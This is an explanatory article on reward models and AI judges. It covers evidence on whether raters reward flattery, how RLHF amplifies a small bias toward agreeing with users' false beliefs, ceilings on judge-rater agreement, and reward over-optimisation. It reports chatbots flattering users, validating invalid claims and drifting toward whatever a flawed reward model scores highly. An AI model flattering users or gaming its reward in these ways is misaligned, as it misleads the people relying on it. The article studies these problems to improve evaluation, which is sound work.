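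The training data suggest how a reward model can come to reward features that raters don't prefer. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the data used to train all four reward models. When only one answer contained jargon, the labels favoured that answer 54.4% of the time. When only one was formatted as a list, they favoured it 65.5% of the time. In ordinary answers, jargon may accompany real expertise, so a reward model can predict many labels correctly by rewarding jargon. The mistake appears only when somebody adds jargon without adding expertise. A reward model with this problem might therefore still get a good agreement score on a test set of ordinary pairs.

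Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct the reward models by training them on extra pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was labeled as worse. Average disagreement with the raters fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but disagreement on sycophancy rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The reward models had already chosen sycophantic answers less often than the raters did, and the extra training widened the gap. The researchers call this overcorrection, which is right if the raters' majority is the standard. But if the flattery added nothing useful, the reward models may have improved by disagreeing with the raters more.

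These results cover only single questions that the raters had not written. Some of the flattery was crude. For example, one rewritten answer about exercise opens by praising the user for an "insightful question". Raters might respond differently to subtler praise of something they had written.

### Validation in three preference data sets

The most detailed evidence against a general preference for flattery among raters comes from Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta. They examined three data sets, HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. In Community Alignment, people from five countries choose among four answers. An AI grader classified each user's claim (for example, as valid, contested or invalid) and rated how strongly each answer validated it, from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation).

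The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more validating minus the share in which it was less validating, in percentage points. The last three rows give this gap for particular kinds of claim.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more validating | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both equally validating | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
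| Preferred answer less validating | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Gap, invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters' preference for validation is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. In the HH-RLHF dataset, for example, the preference is much stronger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones. In the Community Alignment dataset, people slightly preferred answers that challenged invalid moral claims.

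Chatbot Arena doesn't fit this pattern, because its voters favoured validation most when the user had made an invalid claim about morality or a personal relationship. If ties, where both answers were equally validating, were as common in those cases as in the rest of the data set, voters chose the more validating answer in about 74% of the remaining pairs. The overall gaps also look larger without ties, with the more validating answer winning 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment.

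These results don't show that validation caused people to choose an answer. The two answers in a Chatbot Arena pair usually come from different models, and the better model may also be the more agreeable one. The results also depend on the AI grader. The overall gaps were in the same direction with two other graders, but the researchers checked the main grader partly by its agreement with a majority of human labels. Three of the paper's authors labelled 299 examples and discussed their disagreements, and the grader matched their majority label on 92%.

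A chatbot can also become sycophantic for reasons unrelated to raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. In another experiment, a small model trained with an AI judge told to emphasise values such as empathy and social harmony showed a rate of inappropriate agreement 3 points higher than one whose judge was told to play those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect. Randomly chosen values sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it.

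### A more sycophantic chatbot that users liked slightly less

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether users want more flattery than they already get. About 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger or how much tax somebody owed. They first said which way they were leaning. For some decisions they then chatted with an ordinary AI, and for others with one the researchers had told to make them feel confident in their leaning.

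The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. For the modified chatbot, the figure was 77%. Participants rated the modified chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for it again. These differences are tiny, and the last could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign in them that participants wanted more sycophancy.

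The ordinary chatbot's bias also did less harm than most experts had predicted. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% expected a sycophantic chatbot to push people who leaned in opposite directions further apart. But the ordinary chatbot's advice brought their decisions closer together by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and it improved accuracy on questions with right answers. The modified chatbot had no clear effect in either direction. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that regular users expect some flattery and discount it. A rater who did the same could find a flattering answer informative and have good reason to rate it highly.

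The experiment included no chatbot less sycophantic than usual, so, as Conlon and Schwardmann point out, it doesn't show that people dislike sycophancy itself. Companies may already supply about as much sycophancy as users want. When the researchers sent the experiment's opening messages to 102 other models, each model raised, on average, more considerations for the user's leaning than against it.

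### What could reconcile the findings

Much of the apparent conflict comes from what each study compared. Suppose people give 4 out of 7 to a chatbot that condemns them, 5 to one that usually supports them, and 4.9 to one that always does. Comparing the first two would show a strong preference for agreement, while comparing the last two would show a slight dislike of it. Cheng and colleagues made roughly the first comparison, and Conlon and Schwardmann made roughly the second. Cheng and colleagues' affirming chatbot endorsed users about as often as commercial models did, and Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average commercial model. Neither study tested an answer that supports the user on some points and corrects them on others, as a good adviser often would.

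How much raters reward agreement probably also depends on the subject. Many of Conlon and Schwardmann's participants could earn money by deciding well, so they had a reason to value information that contradicted them. People who describe a quarrel with a friend have no such incentive and no calculation to check. This explanation would also fit the large Chatbot Arena gap on invalid moral claims, but not the small gap in HH-RLHF.

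Flattery raised quality ratings even when participants had no personal stake. The effect was smaller for participants who discussed their own conflicts (0.46 points on a seven-point scale) than for those who only imagined being in one (0.64 and 0.90 points). This isn't a clean comparison, because the real conflicts were more ambiguous and the conversations longer. Still, raters who imagine themselves in the user's position may reward agreement much as a user would. The raters in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment simply chose the answer they liked better, and they showed no clear preference for flattery.

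No study here varied the rater's role while keeping the answers fixed. Researchers could do so by asking people to judge answers to their own questions and to other people's, with a balanced answer among the options. The evidence so far supports only the conclusion that raters often choose truthful answers over sycophantic ones, but that some ways of collecting their votes reward validation of people who are in the wrong. An agreement score averaged over all items would not show this. A judge that learned to validate invalid moral claims would score higher on Chatbot Arena's labels and slightly lower on Community Alignment's. Separate scores for valid and invalid claims would show the difference, provided that the developer can decide which claims are valid without relying on the votes.

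### How a small bias grows in training

Even a mild preference for agreement can have a large effect once a developer trains a chatbot on it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when and by how much. Before training, the base chatbot gives answer y to prompt x with probability π₀(y | x). Training increases the average reward r(x, y) but imposes a penalty for moving away from the base chatbot. The optimisation strength β determines how small that penalty is. The best possible result of this trade-off is a chatbot that gives each answer with probability

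π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^(β r(x, y)) / Z,

where Z is the average of e^(βr) over the base chatbot's answers and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training thus multiplies the probability of every answer by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and 30% of the base chatbot's answers agree with it. The reward model gives 1.0 to answers that agree and 0.5 to answers that correct the user, and the optimisation strength is 2:

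| | Agrees | Corrects |
|---|---|---|
| Share before training | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Reward | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Weight, e^(2 × reward) | 7.39 | 2.72 |
| Share × weight | 2.22 | 1.90 |
| Share after training | 54% | 46% |

The last row divides 2.22 and 1.90 by their sum, Z = 4.12. The chatbot corrected the user more often than not before training, but usually agreed afterwards.

Shapira and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Let g be 1 if an answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Then

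(average of g after training) − (average of g before training) = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z.

The covariance, Cov, is taken over the base chatbot's answers and is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. So training makes sycophancy more common exactly when the base chatbot's sycophantic answers tend to have higher weights than its other answers. In the example, the covariance is 2.22 − 0.30 × 4.12 ≈ 0.98. Dividing by 4.12 gives 0.24, the rise from 30% to 54%.

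When β is small, the change is approximately β × Cov(g, r), and its direction depends only on which kind of answer has the higher average reward. If the rewards in the example were reversed, with corrections scoring 1.0, the same training would reduce agreement from 30% to 14%. The size of the change also depends on the base chatbot. If it almost never agrees with the false belief, training has little agreement to amplify.

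Raters' bias need not be large to make a model much more likely to agree with a false belief. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 0.5 means that raters prefer the agreeing answer 62% of the time. That preference would raise agreement with the false belief from 30% to 76% at an optimisation strength of 4, and to 98% at a strength of 10. A reward model might also learn to favour agreement from cases where agreement is warranted. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a data set full of valid claims could teach a model to associate agreement with reward. If the model learned from the 59% figure in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena that agreement adds about 0.35 points of reward, and applied this to false beliefs too, an optimisation strength of 2 would raise agreement from 30% to 47%.

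The average reward can be a poor guide to the effect of training when β is larger. Suppose every correction scores 0.6, while one in ten sycophantic answers is brilliantly written and scores 2.0, and the rest score 0.3. Corrections then have the higher average, 0.6 against 0.47. With β at 0.5, training slightly reduces the share of sycophantic answers, from 30% to 29.5%. With β at 2, it raises that share to 48%, because the exponential weighting makes the few answers with very high scores much more likely. A reward model can therefore score the correction higher in a typical pair and still make a chatbot more sycophantic.

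Agreement can also become more likely if the developer leaves the chatbot unchanged, generates N answers and shows the user the one with the highest reward. In the first example, every agreeing answer outscores every correction, so the user gets a correction only if all N answers are corrections. The chance of agreement is 1 − 0.7ᴺ, which is 51% with two answers and 94% with eight. Shapira and colleagues' theorem for this method has the same form, but uses a power of each answer's rank instead of the exponential weight.

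The mathematics describes an ideal optimum that real training only approximates. Shapira and colleagues also found in experiments that reward gaps in favour of agreement were common and caused chatbots' behaviour to drift. As the theorem allows, sycophancy can either increase or decrease. When Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to select the best of up to 32 answers, two kinds of sycophancy decreased. During the training of Claude 2 by trial and error, some kinds increased. Sycophancy was present before that stage began, so raters' preferences were probably not its only cause.

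Shapira and colleagues propose penalizing answers that agree with the user just enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its original level. In the first example, subtracting 0.5 from the reward for agreeing would make the two rewards equal and keep agreement at 30%. But the penalty is appropriate only when the user is wrong. If the developer applied it to every prompt, it would also penalize the chatbot for telling a user they are right to pay off the credit card.

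## What an agreement score can show when the labels contain errors

Labelling errors that vary at random from rater to rater make good judges look worse than they are, but good judges usually still score higher than bad ones. When many raters share the same errors, the worst judge can get the highest score.

### Agreement on yes/no items

Suppose an AI judge marks sums as correct or incorrect, and researchers compare its marks with human labels. Let a be the share of labels that are right and j the share of the judge's marks that are right. If the judge's errors are independent of the errors in the labels, both are right on aj of the items and both are wrong on (1 − a)(1 − j). There is only one way to be wrong about a yes/no item, so the judge and the label agree in both cases:

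expected agreement = aj + (1 − a)(1 − j)

Suppose each item has two possible labels, 80% of the labels are correct, and a judge's errors are independent of the label errors. A perfect judge then agrees with 80% of the labels, which is the noise ceiling. A judge that is right 90% of the time agrees with 74% (72% where both are right, plus 2% where both are wrong), and one that flips a coin agrees with 50%. If a is the share of correct labels, each point of accuracy adds 2a − 1 = 0.6 points of agreement, so the 10-point accuracy gap between the perfect judge and the 90% judge becomes a 6-point gap in agreement.

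A researcher who knows a can reverse the formula to recover the judge's accuracy:

j = (agreement − (1 − a)) / (2a − 1)

Here, 74% agreement gives (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.9. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), which trains small models to mark answers to test questions, uses the same formula to convert accuracy against AI-written labels into accuracy against human ones. The two sets of labels matched on 97.5% of 3,212 answers, so the correction is small. A model that scores 90% against the AI labels would score about 88% against the human ones. But the conversion assumes independent errors, and a third of the mismatches involved answers that people could reasonably mark either way, which other markers would probably find difficult too.

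Judges often err at different rates on right and wrong answers. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a version of the correction that estimates both rates. This version also assumes that errors are independent and that human error rates are known. Without the correction, every disagreement with a rater counts as the judge's error, even when the rater is wrong.

If the errors aren't independent, the same accuracy can produce very different scores. With labels that are 80% right, a judge that is right 90% of the time could score anywhere from 70%, if it never errs on the same item as the labels, to 90%, if it errs only where they do. Even a perfect judge would be expected to score only 80%, so a score of 85% would suggest that the judge shares some of the raters' mistakes, unless the labels are more accurate than the researchers thought or the test set is small enough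 for chance to explain the score.

*TamilEOT* (2026), a data set for detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished a turn, estimates that 97.1% of its labels are right and warns that a score much above this would mean agreeing with labelling errors. The paper's best model scored 86.13%, so label errors were not yet what limited its score. The estimate rests on one listener's verdicts on 197 clips, three of which turned out to be wrong.

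### Ceilings for correlations

Judges that give marks on a scale need a different ceiling, because researchers usually measure their agreement by correlation. Suppose each item has a true score T, and a panel's average score Y equals T plus random error. The panel's reliability can then be written as a number between 0 and 1, the share of the variation in Y that comes from T:

reliability = Var(T) / Var(Y)

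A perfect judge reports T exactly. Since the error is unrelated to T, the covariance of T and Y is just Var(T), and the judge's correlation with the panel is

Var(T) / √(Var(T) × Var(Y)) = √reliability.

Averaging more raters cancels more of the random error. If one rater has reliability ρ, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For example, a single-rater reliability of 0.5 means that true differences and random errors contribute equally to one person's scores. With five raters, the error variance falls to a fifth, and reliability rises to 2.5 / 3 ≈ 0.83:

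| Raters per item | Reliability of their average | Highest expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 25 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The agreement between two people, which researchers sometimes treat as the ceiling on a judge's agreement score, is usually lower than the true ceiling, because both people's scores contain errors and a perfect judge's do not. In *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, Uto (2026) examined ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners, each scored by two trained raters. The raters' scores had an average weighted kappa of 0.50, while Uto put the ceiling for a scoring program at 0.82.

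The ceiling also depends on which items researchers choose. If the true scores in the table varied half as much, because the test contained only answers of similar quality, the ceiling for five raters would drop from 0.91 to 0.85. A low correlation is therefore weaker evidence against a judge when the answers are similar in quality.

### Cumlin's estimate from uneven panels

Real data sets rarely have the same number of ratings for every item, and raters disagree more about some items than others. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, developed an estimate of the ceiling that allows for both:

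ρ-Perfect = √((V − N) / V)

V is the variance of the items' average ratings. N is the part of V that comes from random error. To find N, a researcher divides the variance of each item's ratings by the number of ratings, then averages the results over all items. If V is 0.80 and every item has five ratings with a variance of 0.50, N is 0.10 and the ceiling is √((0.80 − 0.10) / 0.80) ≈ 0.94. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with three or more ratings each.

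The square of ρ-Perfect predicts the correlation between one panel's ratings and those of a second panel of similar raters. Cumlin checked this by splitting the raters in each of four data sets into two groups. For one collection of speech clips, the predicted and actual correlations were both 0.80. For another, where raters were much less consistent, the predicted correlation was 0.26 and the actual correlation was 0.30.

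Cumlin then used the ceiling to examine DNSMOS Pro, a program that predicts how people will rate the quality of recorded speech:

| Clips | Program's correlation with raters | Ceiling | Program as a share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.873 | 0.954 | 92% |
| Clean | 0.621 | 0.816 | 76% |
| Bursts of distortion | 0.392 | 0.701 | 56% |

The ceiling is lower for the clean and the distorted clips, so noisy labels explain part of the program's poor results on them. The program also falls further short of the ceiling on these clips, so better labels alone would not fix those results.

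### Errors that averaging leaves in place

These ceilings correct only for random error. In Cumlin's method, the "perfect predictor" predicts the average rating that an unlimited number of similar raters would give. If all of those raters prefer long answers, it also gives long answers higher ratings.

The five-rater panel can show how much this matters. Suppose that half of what looked like true variation is really a shared taste for length, unrelated to quality. In units of one rater's random error, the variance of quality is then 0.5 and the variance due to length is 0.5. The raters are exactly as consistent as before, so the formulas still give a reliability of 0.83 and a ceiling of 0.91. A judge that rewards quality and length equally, as the raters do, can reach that ceiling. A judge that measures quality perfectly and ignores length has an expected correlation of only

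0.5 / √(0.5 × 1.2) ≈ 0.65.

With an unlimited number of raters, the biased judge's correlation rises to 1.00, while the perfect judge of quality never gets above 0.71. Collecting more ratings makes the labels more reliable but also widens the biased judge's lead.

Researchers who calculate ceilings often acknowledge this assumption. Uto warns that a bias shared by the raters would make the real ceiling lower than the calculated one. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), a study of how safe streets look to pedestrians, found a correlation of only 0.356 between random halves of its panel. The Spearman–Brown formula converts this to a reliability of 0.525 for the whole panel. The study notes that the resulting ceiling limits agreement with its own participants, not with an ideal observer.

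The assumption that the average vote approaches true quality as votes accumulate is more reasonable for some subjects than for others. Pieper and Voran (2026), in *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements*, use it to derive ceilings on agreement in tests of sound and video. It is plausible for a telephone call, where good quality largely means that the call sounds good to listeners, but much less plausible for financial advice, which can sound good to nearly everyone and still lose money.

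### How a perfect system can come last

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, studied the use of an imperfect source of labels to test systems that may be better than that source. They had AI judges in mind, but their mathematics applies to any source with errors, and they give poorly instructed crowdworkers as an example. In the cases below, humans provide the labels, and the system being tested can be an AI judge, a reward model or a chatbot that answers questions.

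Take 100 yes/no items on which 80 of the majority labels are right. One system copies all the labels, including the 20 wrong ones. A better system is right on the same 80 items and on 10 more. A third is right on everything. Against the labels, the copy scores 100. The better system matches the 80 correct labels and also the 10 wrong labels on the items it gets wrong, for a score of 90. The perfect system matches only the 80 correct labels:

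| System | Items it gets right | Score if errors were independent | Score when it is right wherever the labels are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the labels, or an equally accurate system | 80 | 68 | 100 |
| Better system | 90 | 74 | 90 |
| Perfect system | 100 | 80 | 80 |

Both score columns use the same labels and the same system accuracies. They differ only in how much the systems' errors overlap with the labels' errors, and this difference reverses the ranking. In the last column, a system gains agreement only by repeating the labels' mistakes, so it loses a point for every mistake it corrects. Dorner and colleagues proved that this reversal occurs for any set of yes/no systems that are right wherever the labels are right.

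Real systems don't meet that condition exactly, but they often come close, because better models tend to get right most of what weaker models get right. Dorner and colleagues tried several sources of labels on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. GPT-4's answers were 84% correct, but using them as labels badly distorted the ranking of Claude Sonnet and some hypothetical improved versions of it. Using Llama 3 70B's answers, which were 79% correct, scrambled the order of ten leading models from 2024. Labels made to be only 60% correct, with the errors placed at random, preserved the true rankings almost perfectly.

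Models often choose the same wrong answer on MMLU, so having four options per question softens the effect less than it would if wrong answers were random. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on such questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Labels taken from one model therefore overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

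Apart from the randomly corrupted labels, the imperfect labels in these experiments all came from AI models. Whether human labels cause similar reversals depends on how often AI systems make the same mistakes as human raters. Reward models are the most likely to do so, because they learn from the choices of similar raters. If raters share a preference for confident answers, a reward model that learned this preference would resemble the copy in the table, and one that didn't would lose points. Raters who consult chatbots would increase the overlap between human and AI mistakes.

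### What 85% agreement guarantees

An agreement rate shows how many labels are wrong, but not in which direction. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's answers are labeled good or bad, and 85 of the labels are right. If the 15 mistakes are all bad answers labeled good, the chatbot's score is 15 points too high. If they are all good answers labeled bad, the score is 15 points too low. Mistakes in opposite directions offset each other. Dorner and colleagues showed that, in general, if the labels agree with the correct ones at a rate of r, the score can be biased by up to 1 − r in either direction.

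Comparing two chatbots doubles the possible error, because one score can be too high and the other too low. At 85% agreement, each score can be off by up to 15 points, so a chatbot with 60 good answers out of 100 could score 75 while one with 85 good answers scores 70. The better chatbot is certain to score higher only if the true gap is more than 30 points. Leading models often differ by a few points at most. Without further assumptions, being sure of ranking them correctly would require more than 99% agreement on the answers of every model compared.

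GPT-4's agreement with human raters on MT-Bench was also 85%, excluding ties. Even if every human verdict had been right, that figure alone could not have shown that GPT-4 would rank similar chatbots correctly.

Thirty points is the worst case, and many judges make less lopsided errors. Often the errors distort scores without changing the order. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) considers a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. A system with 50% right answers then scores 60%, and one with 90% scores 84%. The weaker system's score is too high and the stronger one's is too low, but the order is still correct. Subtracting 0.3 from each score and dividing by 0.6 recovers the true figures.

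That correction works because the judge has the same error rates on both systems. If it also rejected 45% of the stronger system's right answers, perhaps because they were unusually concise, the stronger system would score only 52.5%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) argues that comparisons between systems are more fragile than estimates for a single system because error rates measured on one system may not hold for another.

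### Combining cheap labels with correct ones

A developer who can afford a few correct labels can use them to remove the bias from a score based on many cheap labels. In a method called prediction-powered inference, the developer scores a system on many items with cheap labels, scores a small sample with both cheap and correct labels, and adjusts the first score by the average difference between the two. If a chatbot scores 74% on 10,000 answers with cheap labels, and those labels make its score 6 points too low on 200 answers that also have correct labels, the adjusted estimate is 80%.

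This removes the bias on average, but the 6-point adjustment is itself uncertain because it comes from only 200 answers. More cheap labels don't help with that. Dorner and colleagues proved that, for good-or-bad marks, no unbiased method of this kind can stretch the correct labels by a factor of more than

1 / (1 − c²),

where c is the correlation between the cheap marks and the correct ones. They also proved that c² is at most 0.5 when the cheap marks are right no more often than the system they mark (and at least half the time). The factor is then at most 2. A developer who would have needed 1,000 correct labels still needs at least 500, however many cheap ones are available.

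An example shows why the saving is so limited. Suppose a chatbot gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and a marker recognises 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. The marker catches 90 of the 100 wrong answers but also rejects 90 right ones, so half of the reported failures are false alarms. Here c² is 0.39 and the factor is 1.64, so the developer needs about 610 correct labels instead of 1,000. If a yes/no system is right wherever the labels are right and in some other cases too, as in the reversal, the factor is at most 1.125 and the developer still needs at least 889.

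On MMLU and MT-Bench, the largest possible reduction in the number of correct labels needed exceeded a factor of two only when strong models judged a much weaker one, and it was often well below two. Better judges allow larger reductions. A judge that makes a quarter as many mistakes as the system it evaluates could in principle reduce the number needed by a factor of eight. Labels from an imperfect judge are therefore more useful when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when the systems are weak. Dorner and colleagues also conclude that if the majority of a crowd is right less often than the system it judges, its labels are worth little compared with correct ones.

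### When rankings survive

Imperfect labels can still support a sound ranking, even in the worst case, if they are much more accurate than the systems being ranked. The labels for the Tamil telephone clips were an estimated 97.1% accurate, so shared errors could reverse only gaps of up to about 6 points. A system scoring 86% would almost certainly be better than one scoring 75%. Many tests of early chatbots were of this kind, because people could see that some chatbots were plainly worse than others.

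Random errors are also harmless to rankings, given enough items. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) proved in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* that a perfect system has the highest expected score under two conditions. The chance of each labelling error must depend only on the right answer, and the right label must be more likely than any particular wrong one. If 10% of labels are wrong, the perfect system scores 90%, and any system that scores close to that is close to perfect.

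When labels contain errors, majority voting may not be the best use of a labeling budget. Dorner and Hardt proved in *Don't Label Twice* (2024) that a developer who wants to find the better of two yes/no classifiers should collect one label on each of many items instead of several on each of fewer. Suppose the developer can buy 3,000 labels, each right 80% of the time, and the classifiers' accuracies differ by 5 points. With three labels per item, the majority is right 89.6% of the time, and the expected gap between the classifiers' agreement scores is about 4 points on 1,000 items. With one label per item, the expected gap is only 3 points, but it is easier to detect because testing on 3,000 items cuts the random variation by a factor of √3 ≈ 1.7.

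The weak point of this defence is its condition on errors. If a rater marks long answers as better, the rater's errors depend on length, a feature of the item other than the right answer. A system that also favours length makes the same errors, and testing it on more items will not reveal them.

### Checking the errors in a particular test

To find out how label errors are distributed, a developer needs an independent standard for at least a sample of items. The items on which a judge and the gold labels disagree are an obvious choice. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested whether label errors had created the measured advantage of one AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, over another. Of 990 items, a person who could not see the benchmark labels reviewed every one on which either judge disagreed with them. The review increased GPT-6 Astra's advantage by 1.7 points on one task and 3.3 on another, so the labels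 had understated the difference between the judges.

However, reviewing only disagreements would miss the most serious problem, which is errors that the judge shares with the labels. The copy in the 100-item example never disagrees with the labels, so a review of its disagreements would find none of the 20 errors. The sample must also include items on which the judge, the labels and every other system agree. *JEV-as-a-Judge* included such a control sample, although a single human reviewer can share a misconception with the raters who produced the labels.

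The developer should then count errors separately for each system and in each direction. If the labels mark 10% of every system's right answers as wrong and 10% of its wrong answers as right, the ranking is probably safe. If they mark 5% of the weakest system's right answers as wrong and 20% of the strongest system's, it probably isn't. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) reports a check of this kind on an AI judge that scored images made under eight conditions. The judge was slightly harsher than four human raters, but its harshness did not differ detectably between conditions. A bias shared by all conditions cancels when researchers subtract one condition's score from another's.

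The check covered 168 images, or 21 per condition, so it could easily have missed a modest difference. It also treated the raters' average score as correct, so it could not detect a bias they shared with the judge. In any such check, using 200 right answers from each of two systems, with error rates near 10%, leaves the difference between the rates uncertain by about 6 points either way. That is precise enough to explain a 15-point lead, but not to decide between two leading models 2 points apart.

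## Does agreement with raters predict a reward model's results in training?

A reward model can match correct labels and still be a poor guide for training. A test set contains answers collected in advance, whereas training pushes a chatbot towards whatever answers score highest, and these may be unlike anything in the test. For example, a reward model that favours jargon can match many labels on ordinary pairs, but a chatbot trained on its scores would learn to add jargon whether or not it helped.

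### Reward over-optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a chatbot's answers can be optimised against a reward model before they get worse. Human judgments at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model from the InstructGPT project instead and treated its scores as the true quality. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a chatbot's answers against the smaller models, either by reinforcement learning or by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score (best-of-n).

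At first the learned reward and the reference reward both rose. With more optimisation the learned reward kept rising, while the reference reward levelled off and then fell. This is called reward over-optimisation. For best-of-n, the gain in reference reward followed the formula

R = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the chatbot's usual ones, α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how quickly the improvement is lost. The following example sets α to 1 and compares two reward models with different values of β:

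| Answers to choose from | d | Gain if β = 0.2 | Gain if β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 | 0.16 |

The two reward models look similar with 16 answers and very different with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for 60,000. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces d inside the brackets. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning version also fits methods that train a chatbot on preferences without a separate reward model. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a much larger reference model, with 70 billion parameters, and proposed a law that also accounts for the amount of preference data.

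Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the reference reward mainly to answers unlike those the reward model had learned from. Random noise in the learned reward probably can't explain it, because under simple assumptions noise makes the reference reward rise more slowly than the learned one but never makes it fall. Rater error can't be the cause, because the reference labels were correct by definition. Real raters who choose answers that only look good would do further harm, which the experiment leaves out.

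Reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs seemed to withstand optimisation about equally well. This result favours benchmarks, though the researchers call the evidence weak.

### Picking one answer and full training

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested whether scores on their benchmark, *RewardBench 2*, predict results in use. In most of its items, a reward model must pick the one right answer out of four. The team had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 chatbot answers to questions from seven existing tests, including maths and coding. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. *RM-Bench* (2024) also found that reward models with higher benchmark scores chose better answers in maths and coding.

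The result was different in full training, where Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train a chatbot called Tulu with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Before this training, Tulu averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Tulu after training |
|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu, with familiar prompts | 50 to 69 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three weak ones built on Tulu | 6, 22 and 42 | 38.0, 54.2 and 56.4 |
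| Five built on another model or trained on other prompts | 66 to 73 | 54.5 to 58.5 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score barely improved Tulu, raising its average to 54.5. The best average, 60.7, came from training with a reward model that scored only 55.6 on the benchmark.

RewardBench 2 tests correctness and not agreement with votes, but Malik and colleagues also report how often each of the 17 reward models matched human votes from Chatbot Arena. Their figures give these correlations between agreement with the votes and later results:

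| | All 17 reward models | Without the two that agreed least |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best of 16 answers | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Full training | 0.89 | −0.28 |

Agreement with voters therefore identified the two very poor reward models, which matched only 36% and 51% of the votes. Among the other 15, agreement still predicted which would choose good answers, but not which would train a good chatbot. Those 15 had agreement rates between 59.5% and 63.5%, so the comparison tests only small differences, but developers choosing between good reward models also face small differences.

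More recent results are mostly discouraging. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and measured the improvement with another reward model, which they treated as the ground truth. None of the accuracy measures they tried correlated above 0.4 with the improvement, and some correlations were negative. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three benchmarks of individual users' preferences. The benchmarks' rank correlations were 0.09 to 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.03 to 0.37 with results after PPO, so benchmark scores don't always predict even how well a reward model chooses among answers. The coefficients seem to come from ranking only six reward models, which would make them very imprecise.

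### Human votes as both test and outcome

The best evidence that agreement with raters predicts training results comes from Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They trained nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each with a different reward model, put the chatbots on Chatbot Arena and collected 12,190 votes. The reward models' accuracy on earlier Chatbot Arena votes correlated at 0.77 with the chatbots' final ratings. Accuracy on items with verifiable answers was a weaker predictor, and scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings.

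Their training method may have made the outcome easier to predict. Each reward model scored 16 answers that Llama had already written, and Llama was then trained to prefer the highest-scoring answer to another of the 16. Unlike PPO, this method doesn't repeatedly generate new answers as Llama changes, so Llama has fewer chances to learn to exploit flaws in the reward model. In this respect the method resembles best-of-n.

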